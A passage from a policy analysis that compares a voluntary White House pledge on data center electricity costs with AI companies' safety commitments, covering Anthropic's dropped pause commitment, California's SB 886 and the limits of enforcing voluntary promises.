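Companies did worst on the security of model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero. (Wang and colleagues also give a figure of 22.9%, but 17% fits the individual scores they describe.) The average was 34% for encouraging outsiders to report flaws, for instance by paying bounties, and half the companies scored zero. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared safety information with the government. All 16 companies reported their models' capabilities, which also helps them advertise the models.

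A company could have kept its word and still scored low. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish anything, so a company could have guarded its weights well without saying so, and there are good security reasons not to. Other scores were probably too high. The average for watermarking was 92%, partly because companies that make no audio or images passed automatically. Meta got credit on child protection for its partnerships with child safety groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

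The scores also cannot show whether the promises changed anything, because a company might have run the same tests without promising to. Wang and colleagues suggested that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment, partly to clarify what the commitment had led them to do differently. They also advised governments to tailor commitments to each kind of company, which the White House did not do when it extended the ratepayer pledge to utilities.

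The White House's page on the pledge, which was signed in March, lists the signatories but not what each one has built or paid for. There appears to be no public audit of compliance.

### Anthropic's dropped commitment to pause

Anthropic went further than the 2023 commitments when it published its Responsible Scaling Policy that September. The policy required Anthropic to have stricter safeguards ready if a model reached a certain level of dangerous ability. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organization GovAI, explains that the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put those safeguards in place in time. Anthropic dropped that commitment on February 24, 2026, by coincidence the same day Trump announced the ratepayer pledge.

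Anthropic (2026) explained that its thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them did not show that the risk was high. The company supported a long laboratory trial to find out more. The results were still ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

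Anthropic's other reasons were that the political climate was hostile to regulation and that no company could achieve some safeguards alone. According to the research organization RAND, protecting model weights against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. An Anthropic executive told TIME that it didn't make sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead," according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

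The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company agreed to publish safety goals, which it calls "nonbinding but publicly-declared," and a report on its models' risks every three to six months. Outside experts will review those reports in some circumstances.

*Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by Zvi in a newsletter on AI, says that many outsiders believe Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some conclude no AI company's safety promises are worth much. Anthropic answers that it changed the policy before its models reached the levels with the hardest requirements. If so, it did not strictly break the promise. But a promise to pause is useful only if it holds when pausing is expensive, and Anthropic withdrew it as that point came closer.

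The old policy did have effects. Anthropic activated stricter safeguards against chemical and biological weapons in May 2025, and says it developed them to comply with its own rules. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months of the policy's first version, and lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union later drew on the idea. Anthropic therefore kept its promise while compliance was manageable, but rewrote it when compliance threatened to become very burdensome.

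### Signatories and state power rules

In July, Matthew Freedman, a lawyer at the consumer group The Utility Reform Network, accused technology companies of signing the ratepayer pledge while "simultaneously opposing efforts at the state level" to hold them to it, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump expands a voluntary pledge to protect consumers from high utility bills*. He was talking about California, where the main dispute was over SB 886, a bill by Democratic state senator Steve Padilla. The bill would require the state utility commission to set a large-load tariff for data centers, with long contracts, early exit fees and full payment for the transmission upgrades the data centers cause.

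*SB 886* (2026), a June analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Utilities and Energy, lists the Data Center Coalition, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group, the trade association TechNet and the utility Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) among the bill's registered opponents. None of the seven companies that signed the pledge in March is on the list.

Ortiz and Johnson (2026) reported in *The Data Center Backlash Is Here* that state filings did not show Google, OpenAI, Meta or Microsoft lobbying California lawmakers directly on data centers in 2026. However, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI belong to the Data Center Coalition, which opposed nearly every bill to regulate data centers. Amazon itself lobbied on several of the bills. Ortiz and Johnson count it among the companies hoping to stop or weaken the bills, but do not give its position on any particular one. Amazon did not respond to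 their request for comment.

Freedman's charge is therefore well supported against the trade groups but less so against individual technology companies, which do not control every position their trade groups take. Still, a company can publicly disagree with its trade group, and no technology company was on the committee's list of the bill's supporters.

PG&E is the clearest case of a signatory opposing such a rule. It opposed SB 886 in June, signed the pledge in July and still opposed the bill in August, when a spokesman said it would add "rigid, duplicative requirements" and could raise customers' costs (St. John, 2026, *Major data center bills advance in California despite industry pushback*). The bill did partly overlap with a rule PG&E had already requested, which makes new customers on the high-voltage grid pay the initial cost of their transmission facilities. The commission had approved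 an interim version of that rule, but unlike the bill, it doesn't cover the cost of generating power for data centers.

The Data Center Coalition replied that lawmakers should not single out data centers, and that mandatory power reductions in an emergency could interrupt computing for health care and government services. The pledge does not require such reductions. The version of the bill that the committee considered in June also required data centers to fund enough new zero-carbon power for half their hourly needs, and to pay part of the state's wildfire costs. A signatory could oppose these terms without breaking the pledge. The committee recommended removing the zero-carbon requirement, partly because buying too much new power could raise other customers' bills.

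In 2025, lawmakers removed a separate data center rate from an earlier Padilla bill after PG&E and the same trade groups opposed it, according to the real estate news outlet Bisnow. The pledge does not seem to have changed the groups' approach.

In late August, California lawmakers announced a compromise negotiated with Governor Newsom's participation, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026). KQED's *Newsom Signs New Restrictions on Data Center Development* reports that Newsom signed SB 886 and a companion bill, AB 2383, on September 21. *Nation-Leading Data Center Regulations Head to Governor's Desk*, from Senator Steve Padilla's office, says the two bills require data centers to pay for the transmission upgrades needed to connect them, all the generation needed to serve them, and a larger share of wildfire costs. Padilla said the bills would make the industry's promises "legally enforceable."

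In January, before it signed the pledge, Microsoft backed the rate proposed in Wisconsin for very large customers and said the rate could be a model for other states, TechInformed reported. Microsoft supported a strict rate there while belonging to a group that fought one in another state. The terms differed, so this isn't necessarily hypocrisy, but a state commission cannot assume that a company will accept a proposed rate just because it signed the pledge.

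### Whether performance can be measured

A state commission can check the main power promises with meters and invoices. If a utility spends $80 million on a substation for one data center and the company pays $65 million, the company is $15 million short. People can dispute how much a company owes for a shared power line, but the dispute is over a dollar amount.

Nobody has a comparable measure of how dangerous a model is. Anthropic knew more about its own models than any regulator did, and it still could not tell whether they had passed its biological threshold. A company's past record doesn't help much either. If each careless release had a 1% chance of causing a disaster, a company could make ten of them and still have about a 90% chance of avoiding disaster, so a clean record would be weak evidence that it had been careful.

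The contrast is smaller for promises about procedure. An outsider can check whether a company published a safety report or let independent experts test a model before release, and Wang and colleagues mostly scored steps like these. Some of the power promises, such as the one to make backup generators available "whenever possible," are hard to check. A law on frontier AI can avoid part of the measurement problem by requiring procedures, though a company could follow all of them and still release a dangerous model.

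### Whether a regulator can turn the promise into a duty

Newsom signed SB 886 less than seven months after the March ceremony at the White House. California could act that fast because it already had a commission with the staff and legal powers to set electricity rates, and the legislature only had to tell it which costs to assign to data centers. The commission expected to spend $750,000 to $2 million setting up the new system and at most about $1.2 million a year after that. According to an early analysis by the California Legislature (2026), violating the commission's orders under the bill would be a crime.

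California has also made some AI safety promises enforceable through SB 53, but developers can still rewrite them. Anthropic issued three more versions of its scaling policy in April and May 2026. Frequent revision makes sense for a technology that changes quickly, but it limits what the public can rely on. A data center, by contrast, cannot revise its own electricity rate. Anthropic also meets its duties under laws like SB 53 partly through a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, so the state may not be able to enforce a promise made in the scaling policy.

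A regulator that did for frontier AI what the California commission does for power would have to decide for itself which safeguards are good enough. It would need staff who can evaluate frontier models, and most people with that skill work for the AI companies.

### Whether the harm can be repaid

Money can undo most of the damage when a company shifts its costs onto a utility's other customers. If it shifts $20 million, it can pay that amount back, and a household that overpaid by $50 can get a $50 credit. Refunds aren't automatic, because commissions generally cannot reopen rates they have already approved unless they made those rates subject to refund. A credit in 2029 also comes too late for a family whose power was shut off in 2027 over an unpaid bill.

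Money can also make up for some AI failures, such as the cost of restoring a company's computers after a model breaks into them, but not for deaths from a biological weapon. The theft of model weights may also be permanent, because a developer cannot recover every copy of a stolen file, and whoever has a copy can try to strip out its safeguards. This makes it worrying that companies had their worst public record on the commitment to protect model weights.

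This difference affects how long a government can safely wait before intervening. A commission can let a company try to keep its promise voluntarily and step in if it fails, because most of the loss up to that point is money. With a model that could cause mass deaths, any useful check has to come before release, and perhaps before training.

### Whether a company that keeps its word loses ground

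Grid connections usually cost little compared with the rest of a data center project. If a company spends $30 billion on a campus and has to pay $300 million for the lines and substations that serve it, keeping the promise adds 1% to the cost. Freedman told St. John that data center developers "don't really care about costs" and are focused on speed and on being close to Silicon Valley. He opposes the developers, but if he is right, they can keep a promise that costs money without falling behind.

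Competition may make the pledge's commitment to new power supply harder to keep, even if companies pay for every substation. TechInformed reported in March that gas turbine manufacturers had backlogs through 2030. A company that waited for its own new power plant before opening a data center could fall years behind a competitor that connected to the existing grid.

Keeping many of the most important promises in frontier AI takes time, and a few months can decide which company has the best model. According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), the leading companies could in theory slow down at any time, but competition, profit and Trump's opposition make it hard to do so together. Anthropic and OpenAI were also heading toward potentially record-breaking stock market listings, although OpenAI said it would not go public in 2026. Semafor reported that the heads of Anthropic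 and Google DeepMind doubted that any one company could slow down without regulation.

Companies can still make some safety promises alone. In September, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators offices, badges and company laptops so that they could monitor its safety practices. Sam Altman called this a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same, adding that it didn't need to wait for legislation or an exemption from competition law before addressing safety. A pause is much more likely to need a law that applies to competitors too, because it delays a company's models. Evaluators cost money and reduce secrecy, but they need not cause a delay.

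### Whether the comparison is fair

The ratepayer pledge concerns electricity, so it would be unreasonable to fault it for omitting safety risks such as biological weapons. A closer counterpart to it is the voluntary framework for testing models that Trump ordered in June. The administration has kept that framework secret, while the pledge is public, but the government has much more power to back the framework. It forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June, and it has no similar way to shut down a data center that shifts costs onto its neighbors. AI companies may well take the framework more seriously than the pledge as a result.

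A fair comparison would also treat voluntary pledges and legislation separately. The ratepayer pledge resembles the 2023 safety commitments, which companies also made publicly to a president. The energy bill awaiting Trump's signature corresponds to the FRONTIER Act, which Congress has not passed.

Even on these terms, the comparison shows which harms from AI the government has chosen to address and how. Trump held two public signing events about electricity costs, and Congress then passed a binding charge on data centers. His June order on frontier models covers only hacking, and Congress has passed no general safety law for them. Supporters of such a law can fairly cite this as evidence of the government's priorities.

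The ratepayer pledge is weaker evidence that officials don't care about the other risks. Voters were complaining about bills they could see, and state commissions already existed to divide the costs, so a government might reasonably have started with electricity. But the conditions that make a voluntary pledge tolerable for power bills are mostly missing for frontier AI, so the pledge is a poor precedent for relying on promises there.

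### Broken promises as deceptive business practices

Breaking a public promise can be illegal even if the promise sets no penalty. The Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive claims, roughly those likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their choices. This power also covers companies that don't do what they said they would. In 2011 Facebook settled the agency's charges that it had deceived users by failing to keep its privacy promises.

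The ratepayer pledge would make a harder case. Facebook's users could decide what to share partly based on what the company told them, but most households cannot choose their electric utility or the data centers it serves, so the agency would struggle to show that the pledge had affected anything they bought. The wording would also help a company defend itself, because it is hard to prove that someone failed to act "to the greatest extent possible," as the July signatories promised to do. A company could also break its promise without having deceived anyone, if it meant the promise in March but changed its mind by December.

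A false claim of compliance would be easier to pursue. Suppose a company advertised that its data center had cost local households nothing, after a state commission had found that those households paid $20 million toward its substation. A state attorney general could point to a false statement of fact. State law can cover companies' statements about their conduct as well as their products. In 2002 the California Supreme Court let a consumer lawsuit go ahead over Nike's public statements about working conditions in the factories that made its shoes, and Nike later settled.

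AI safety promises fit consumer law somewhat better, because businesses do choose between models and may rely on a developer's assurances. Anthropic's dropped commitment would still be hard to challenge. The company announced the change and gave its reasons, so customers who bought its services afterward could not easily claim to have been misled. A customer who signed a long contract in 2025 because of the promise to pause would have a better complaint, but would probably have to show that the promise was misleading when Anthropic made it.

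Even a successful case might achieve little. The Federal Trade Commission usually cannot fine a company for a first violation of this kind, so the most likely result is an order to stop making the claim. That order would not by itself refund households that had already paid for someone else's substation.
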